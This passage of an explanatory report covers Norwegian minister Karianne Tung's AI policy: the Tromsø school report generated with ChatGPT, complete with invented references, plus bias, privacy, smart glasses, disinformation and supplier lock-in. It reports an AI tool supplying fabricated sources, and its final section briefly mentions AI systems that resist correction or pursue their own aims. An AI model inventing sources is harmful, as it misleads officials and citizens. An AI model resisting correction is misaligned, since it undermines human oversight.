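It was harder to prove that AI had written the text. A commercial detector, ZeroGPT, estimated that AI had generated 9 of the 18 references, but it handles Norwegian badly. iTromsø built its own detector by giving a language model examples of AI-written text and of municipal documents from before 2020. This detector found strong similarities to AI text in important passages on research and the best interests of children. The newspaper reported this as a likeness, not as proof.

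The chat logs could settle the matter, but the municipality refused to release them. It changed its reasons several times and argued that the logs were not documents. iTromsø, the newspaper Nordlys and NRK complained. iTromsø then discovered that the municipality had already sent the logs to the consultancy PwC, which was investigating the affair, and argued that they must therefore be documents that others could read too. After several months the county governor, who handles such appeals, decided that the freedom of information act covers chat logs.

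iTromsø received several hundred pages and published its findings in September 2025. Officials had used ChatGPT to generate the report and had asked it which schools the municipality could close. The project manager had also instructed it not to quality-check text and sources.

PwC had by then concluded that the municipality was not ready to use AI. The municipality had no systems for responsible use, no training and nobody in charge of AI. It withdrew the report, and both the head of education and the municipal chief executive had to step down. Giske and colleagues count both departures among the consequences of the affair, but the chief executive's resignation on 30 September also had other causes. It followed new whistleblower complaints, and iTromsø had already revealed close to 300 contracts, worth more than 200 million kroner, that the municipality might have entered into illegally.

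### Would the guidance have caught the error?

The rule about prompts would have made little difference, because the problem was not leaked information. A plagiarism check might have found the copied pages, but probably not the invented references, which had no original to match. The advice not to rely on a language model as a reference work would have helped most, because it applies before the error occurs.

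Quality control would also have worked if it had included looking up the 18 references, which might have taken an afternoon. In its draft, the agency asks employees to read through the text and check its quality, but does not explicitly tell them to look up every reference.

Even good advice is of little help to somebody who asks the tool not to check. A second reader would have been a better safeguard, especially one who knew how the text was produced. Programmers were supposed to give their reviewers this information, and a similar rule for reports would have given Tromsø's managers a reason to look at the sources. They would still have had to act on it, and according to iTromsø they had already ignored one warning.

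The reporters used AI extensively themselves. They connected a language model to thousands of pages of municipal documents and had it point to the source of each answer. They used it to find information, then checked the documents and visited the schools. This is fairly close to what the agency recommended, and it suggests that Tromsø's mistake lay more in how its officials worked than in the technology they chose.

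Tung's target probably did not cause the scandal. The municipality's shortage of money and the working group's lack of expertise on schools are more obvious explanations. But the municipality would have counted as a success under the target, even though it had neither training nor anyone responsible for AI at the time.

### Legal safeguards in casework

A wider objection to hurrying public bodies into AI is that it can weaken the protection people have when the state makes decisions about them. Under the Public Administration Act, a body must give reasons for a decision. The EU's data protection regulation, which applies in Norway, also gives people a right to information about how others process their data. In *Veiledning for ansvarlig utvikling og bruk av kunstig intelligens i offentlig sektor*, Schultz connects these rules with the practical aim that a person should learn enough to either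 accept the decision or challenge it.

A language model can write a convincing justification for almost any outcome. If a caseworker decides to refuse an application and then has AI supply the reasons, the applicant gets a well-written letter that may have little to do with why she was refused. She may then argue the wrong point in her appeal. Giske and colleagues thought something similar was perhaps the most serious part of the Tromsø affair, where officials had replaced analysis of local conditions with empty policy language and invented sources.

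Tromsø was also unusually well equipped to discover it: the city had angry parents, a university with education experts, and a newsroom that spent several years' worth of working time on the story. By contrast, someone refused a disability benefit has a deadline for appealing and often no lawyer.

The government responded in the Digitalisation strategy that AI systems must comply with existing law whether or not the EU AI Act covers them, and that it would strengthen the guidance. The legal point is correct, since applicants keep their right to an explanation even if an office has bought Copilot. But the safeguard only works if somebody can find out how the office reached its decision. Complaints from three newsrooms led to the county governor's ruling on chat logs, which has made that easier.

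## Which dangers of AI did she speak about, and what did she propose?

Tung usually said that the law should deal with the dangers of AI, through either Norway's existing laws or the EU AI Act, which Norway was going to adopt. Her critics shared many of her worries but thought this kind of protection came too late. The disagreement was sharpest in the summer of 2026, over AI glasses that can film people without their noticing. Tung first saw no need for new rules and then wanted stricter ones, but she never supported a ban. Her successor announced a temporary ban less than a month after he took over.

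### Bias

An AI system can treat people unfairly even if nobody intended it to. If caseworkers used to check benefit claims from one part of town more often than others, they will have found more errors there, and a model that learns from their cases may pick out the same people for still more checks. Someone who needs a disability benefit has to apply to Nav even if they distrust its system, whereas a bank customer can change banks.

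Corneliussen, Iqbal and colleagues examined the risk of discrimination from AI for the Norwegian directorate for children, youth and family affairs in *Bruk av kunstig intelligens i offentlig sektor og risiko for diskriminering* (2022). The researchers, from the institute Vestlandsforsking and the consultancy Rambøll, surveyed public bodies and interviewed some of those with AI projects that involved personal data. Only 3 per cent of respondents thought AI could increase the risk of discrimination. The researchers knew of cases abroad where AI had led to discrimination. One was COMPAS, which American courts used to estimate whether offenders would commit new crimes and which discriminated against African Americans.

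The low figure is less alarming given that the typical public body in 2022 had no AI system that used personal data. Most respondents were also sceptical of letting AI make decisions without a person involved. But the researchers thought public bodies should prepare, and recommended a common standard for handling the risk, audits of AI projects, national certification of AI for the public sector and an advisory service. They finished in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, so their survey describes the public sector just before most office workers got access to generative AI.

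In her second week as minister, Tung commented on an online advertisement in which the bank SpareBank 1 Østlandet had used an AI-generated image. According to the Wikipedia article *Karianne Tung*, she said that such images must comply with the law, particularly the rules on equality, discrimination and marketing, and that the government would work on a strategy for regulating and using AI.

Anyone can see a picture in an advertisement and complain about it, but an applicant whom a model has selected for extra checks sees only her own case and has nothing to compare it with. The researchers wanted audits because somebody has to examine many cases together to find the pattern. The Digitalisation strategy that followed in 2024 made inclusion and equal treatment one of its seven principles, which is much more general than what the researchers had recommended.

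### Privacy and Meta's training plans

In early June 2024 Tung said she would ask to meet Meta, the American company that owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta planned to train AI on people's posts there. She wanted a detailed account of the plan and thought the company should show more consideration for users' privacy on all its platforms. About a week later Meta paused the plan. Tung praised the decision but said she expected a "real and simple solution for users", and called for regulation where companies have too much power, according to *Karianne Tung*.

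The timing alone does not show that her request had much to do with the pause. A Norwegian minister can embarrass a company of Meta's size, but a meeting gives her no power over it. Tung and the education minister, Kari Nessa Nordtun, did meet Meta, Google, Snapchat and TikTok in December 2024, but to discuss protecting children on social media. Norwegian media reported that the meeting was tense at times.

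### The AI glasses

Meta's smart glasses, made with Ray-Ban and Oakley, look like ordinary glasses but have a camera, a microphone and an AI assistant. They raise two privacy problems, since the wearer may film strangers secretly and Meta may keep the recordings. Digi.no's *SV vil forby Meta-briller* (2026) mentions an American lawsuit in which a law firm claimed that users cannot opt out of having their recordings stored for analysis. Meta answered that its employees review the material to improve the product, and that its privacy rules explain this.

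Tung had told parliament that existing Norwegian law protected people well enough against illegal surveillance. *Vil ikke forby overvåkningsbriller* (Trong-Johansen, 2026) reported on 26 June that she did not want to ban surveillance glasses. It also quoted the AI researcher Inga Strümke, who found the whole thing a bit dystopian. A few days later Kirsti Bergstø, leader of the Socialist Left Party (SV), demanded a ban with possible exceptions for people with special needs.

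Tung replied in the newspaper Klassekampen on 9 July that a ban on smart glasses would not happen "on my watch" and that "we cannot ban everything we don't like" (Nag, 2026, *Tung sier nei til brilleforbud*; both quotes translated from Norwegian). ABC Nyheter's *Tung* (2026) also reported the second remark, which her opponents repeated for the rest of the summer. One of the pictures in Nag's article shows her looking at Meta's glasses for the first time, according to its caption. By the time of the interview, she had been defending the existing rules for at least two weeks.

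She set out her reasoning in an opinion piece for Digi.no on 11 August, *Vi skal regulere teknologien* (2026). The data protection rules, the Copyright Act and the Penal Code already limit how people may film others and use the recordings, whether they film with a phone, a camera pen or glasses. She argued that if Norway wrote new rules for every product, it would always be regulating yesterday's technology. She also pointed out that the glasses can read text aloud and describe the surroundings to people with impaired sight.

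Tung called herself a technology optimist in the piece, but she criticized Meta, writing that the company had long been bad at protecting privacy and had taken too many liberties. She advised people not to buy the glasses without finding out what they do. She also thought nobody should activate facial recognition on them, which would let wearers identify strangers and look up information about them. She noted that the EU AI Act would in principle treat this as high-risk, but that Norway had not yet made the regulation law.

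The piece was a reply to Kristina Fritsvold Nilsen, editor-in-chief of Digi.no, who had said Tung was, as usual, uncritical of the technology giants. Tung had compared the glasses to a knife, which people can also misuse. Nilsen (2026) answered in *Karianne Tung ser verden gjennom rosenrøde Meta-briller* that Norway has banned knives in public places since 1993, except for work, outdoor life and other respectable purposes. Threats and killings were already illegal, but politicians also wanted to prevent them. Nobody is afraid of a girl scout with a knife on her rucksack, and Nilsen thought the law could make a similar exception for blind people's glasses.

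Tung called this a gross simplification, since a knife can kill and nobody developed smart glasses to hurt people. She was right that the harms differ greatly in seriousness. But Nilsen was arguing about when the law should intervene, and the case for acting early may be stronger for smart glasses, because people harmed with them may not know it, whereas a stabbing victim does.

This was also the main objection of Hans-Petter Nygård-Hansen, a commentator in Computerworld Norway. In *Karianne Tung har snudd, men Meta har tiden på sin side*, Nygård-Hansen (2026) wrote that criminal law does little to help people who never discover that somebody filmed them. He added that the Data Protection Authority had pointed out a gap in one of the laws Tung relied on, because the data protection regulation does not generally cover what private individuals do with the glasses in private settings. In early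 August the authority, which Tung could not instruct, asked parliament to consider stopping sales until rules were in place.

On 25 August Tung changed her position. Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Tung vil ha strengere regulering av smartbriller* (2026) announced that she wanted stricter regulation of smart glasses and an expert group to advise on it, and that she was asking employers to consider their own rules. Two days later, in *Smartbriller og liknende enheter skal reguleres*, Tung (2026) wrote that she was most scared of facial recognition in the street being combined with everything the companies already know about people. She wanted the experts to look specifically at a ban on using facial recognition to identify people nearby, but still saw little point in banning individual products.

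The Consumer Council's Finn Myrstad was pleased that the government would consider a ban on facial recognition, but asked shops to stop selling the glasses until it was clear whether they were legal. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil ha strengere regulering av smartbriller*, Bergstø found the proposal too meek because it did not solve the problem of hidden recording. Nygård-Hansen credited Tung with a real change of course and did not want to use it against her, but he complained that she had chosen the slowest tools available. The experts would give advice, the ministry would study it and send any proposals out for consultation, and only then could parliament pass a law, while the glasses became a normal part of everyday life.

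Her successor, Torgeir Micaelsen, eventually went further. On his first day, 11 September, he told NRK that the glasses were an *uting*, roughly "a bad thing", but would not say that the government should ban them, according to Digi.no. On 5 October he announced a temporary ban in selected places. Digi.no's *Regjeringen vil ha midlertidig forbud mot KI-briller på utvalgte steder* (2026) lists parks, beaches, museums, shopping centres, schools, playgrounds, health institutions and gyms with changing rooms among the candidates. The ministry planned exceptions for vulnerable groups and some socially useful purposes.

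The same news report describes this as the opposite of Tung's conclusion. That is true of the ban itself, but the rest of the plan is rather similar. Micaelsen also wanted an expert group to advise on permanent rules, as Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Vil innføre midlertidig forbud mot KI-briller* (2026) confirms, and like her he wanted to protect those who really benefit from the glasses. He changed the order, putting restrictions before the long study. He still needed parliament to pass a bill, so the glasses remained legal for the time being.

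Haraldsen cited the glasses as an example of a new technology that Tung had handled badly. Tung's position in July is the hardest to defend, because she was very confident in laws that the Data Protection Authority considered insufficient. Her position in August was more reasonable, because she wanted expert advice before any ban. But by then she had spent two months arguing that the existing rules were enough.

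### Disinformation and democracy

Two weeks after Tung became minister, somebody used a fake X account in her name to falsely announce that the former prime minister Gro Harlem Brundtland had died. A hoax like this can work without AI if people trust the name and read in a hurry, but generative AI makes it much easier to add a deepfake, an imitation of a real person, in which the minister appears to read out the news herself.

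Realistic AI video became a political issue in February 2024, when the Liberal Party called for faster regulation. Tung had already said she wanted the EU AI Act in Norwegian law as soon as possible, and the Liberals supported her, according to *Karianne Tung*. Before a trip to Brussels in late January, she said her ministry was preparing a "fast track" (translated from Norwegian) instead of waiting for the final text. In Digi.no's *IT-ministeren til Brüssel for å diskutere KI-regulering* (2024), she promised a solid, technology-neutral law that would protect Norwegian values.

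Progress on the law was fairly slow despite the fast track. In March 2025 Tung hoped to have it in place by summer 2026, but in August 2026 she was still writing about it in the future tense. Some of the delay was outside her control, because Norway adopts such rules through the European Economic Area. But it weakens her general argument for relying on broad laws instead of rules for particular products, since the broad law was not in place when she needed it.

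She also wanted people to be able to recognise AI images. In June 2025, after reports that shops were selling products with pictures customers suspected were AI-generated, she said producers should label such images. The Digitalisation Agency gave public bodies similar advice about their own images. Labels help when producers are careless, but people who set out to deceive, for example by announcing a death from a fake account, are unlikely to use them.

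Elections were mainly another minister's responsibility. In June 2024 the government appointed an expert group on AI and elections, led by Niels Nagelhus Schia. The group studied that year's major elections abroad and presented its report before Norway voted in 2025. The local government minister, Kjersti Stenseng, welcomed the report in a press release.

The experts concluded that AI brings no major new threats to elections but mostly makes existing ones worse. They were most concerned about trust in elections, the media and information in general. Schia warned that exaggerating the danger could damage that trust too. The fake news of Brundtland's death fits this assessment quite well, because it was an old kind of deception that AI would only have made more convincing.

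Several of the group's recommendations had little to do with technology. It wanted election authorities with enough staff and expertise, strong edited news media, and voters who habitually check sources. It also wanted the authorities to stay in contact with the platform companies, and Norway to quickly adopt the EU AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's rules for online platforms. Tung was responsible for delivering the AI Act, so the experts' advice supported her priority but also made the delay more awkward.

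Abroad, Tung spoke about democracy in broader terms. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 18 February 2026, she told the news agency ANI, in English, that making sure AI benefits "everyone, every society, and every country" was a top priority for Norway. She was happy that Norway and India shared a "democratic approach to AI" and saw a need for global standards and agreements, according to The Tribune's *Happy that Norway, India share democratic approach to AI to benefit everyone* (2026). She also saw enormous potential for cooperation on ethical and trustworthy AI under the new trade agreement between India and the European Free Trade Association, which includes Norway.

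She seems to have used "democratic" mainly to mean that everybody should have access to the technology and share in its benefits. She praised India's work on digital inclusion and said Norway, too, wanted to leave nobody behind. This is a worthy aim, but her critics raised a different concern that summer. The lawyer Ida Thorsrud, whom Nilsen quotes, feared that AI glasses would push Norway towards a surveillance society that threatens democracy. That could happen even if everyone had access to AI. Tung did not tell ANI which standards she had in mind or who should enforce them.

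### Dependence on foreign suppliers

Many public bodies that followed Tung's call to use AI did so with American products such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. If an office keeps its documents with one supplier and builds its routines around that supplier's assistant, switching becomes expensive, even if prices rise or the terms change. The IT industry calls this lock-in. Governments also face a political risk, because a foreign supplier has to obey the laws of its own country.

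Tung warned about this on 23 June 2026. She wanted Norway to spread its risk, reduce lock-in and make room for more Norwegian and European suppliers, according to *Regjeringen varsler ny skypolitikk og strategi for åpen kildekode* (Resvoll, 2026). The government therefore planned a new policy for cloud services, where customers store data and run programs on a supplier's machines, and a strategy for open-source software, which anyone may inspect, use and adapt. Open source makes it easier to change suppliers, although somebody still has to run and maintain the programs.

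She had also supported a domestic alternative. After promising the National Audit Office language models for Norwegian and Sámi, she took part in the launch of a Norwegian language model at the National Library. But a model is only part of what an office buys from Microsoft, which also supplies its word processor, email and storage.

Less than a month after her warning, Åsnes (2026) reported in the Klassekampen profile *Meir av alt, raskare* that people accused Tung of acting as a cheerleader for American technology giants. He noted that everyone agreed she was enthusiastic about the job, and asked whether she was too enthusiastic. The profile opens with Tung giving the first speech at an industry conference on AI in the basement of the old American embassy in Oslo.

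Tung did criticise these companies, in her remarks on Meta and her warning about lock-in, so the charge is too simple if it means that she had nothing critical to say about them. A blogger who debated AI with her in Trondheim, and who was deeply worried about the adoption targets, wrote in *debating ai with politicians at samfundet* that she was more knowledgeable and nuanced in person than the media often suggest. The charge is stronger as a criticism of her priorities, because she gave the warning about lock-in more than two years after she announced the 80 per cent target, when many offices had already chosen their suppliers.

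Haraldsen made a similar criticism after Tung left office. He thought she had been hesitant and unclear in responding to geopolitical change and the power of the big technology companies, and had handled digital sovereignty, a country's control over its own data and systems, badly. The June announcement set a fairly clear direction, but Tung left less than three months later, so Micaelsen inherited most of the work of carrying it out.

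### Advanced AI

Some researchers worry less about how people use AI than about losing control of systems much more capable than today's. Tung and Støre promised in the Digitalisation strategy that "we" would steer the technology, but they were writing about society's political choices and did not discuss what to do about an AI system that resists correction or pursues aims of its own. The dangers in Tung's articles on AI glasses likewise come from companies and the people who wear the glasses.

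Tung's official calendar at regjeringen.no lists an event in Oslo about a Norwegian centre for *KI-sikkerhet*. Norwegian uses *sikkerhet* for both safety and security, so such a centre might test whether advanced models behave as intended, protect AI systems against hackers, or do both. The entry suggests that she was willing to discuss the subject, but it doesn't show that she supported the centre or shared the researchers' worries about loss of control.

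On 13 November 2026, two months after she left, the ministry under Micaelsen appointed a fast-working expert group to assess the consequences of AI for Norway's fundamental security interests, according to Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser* (2026).
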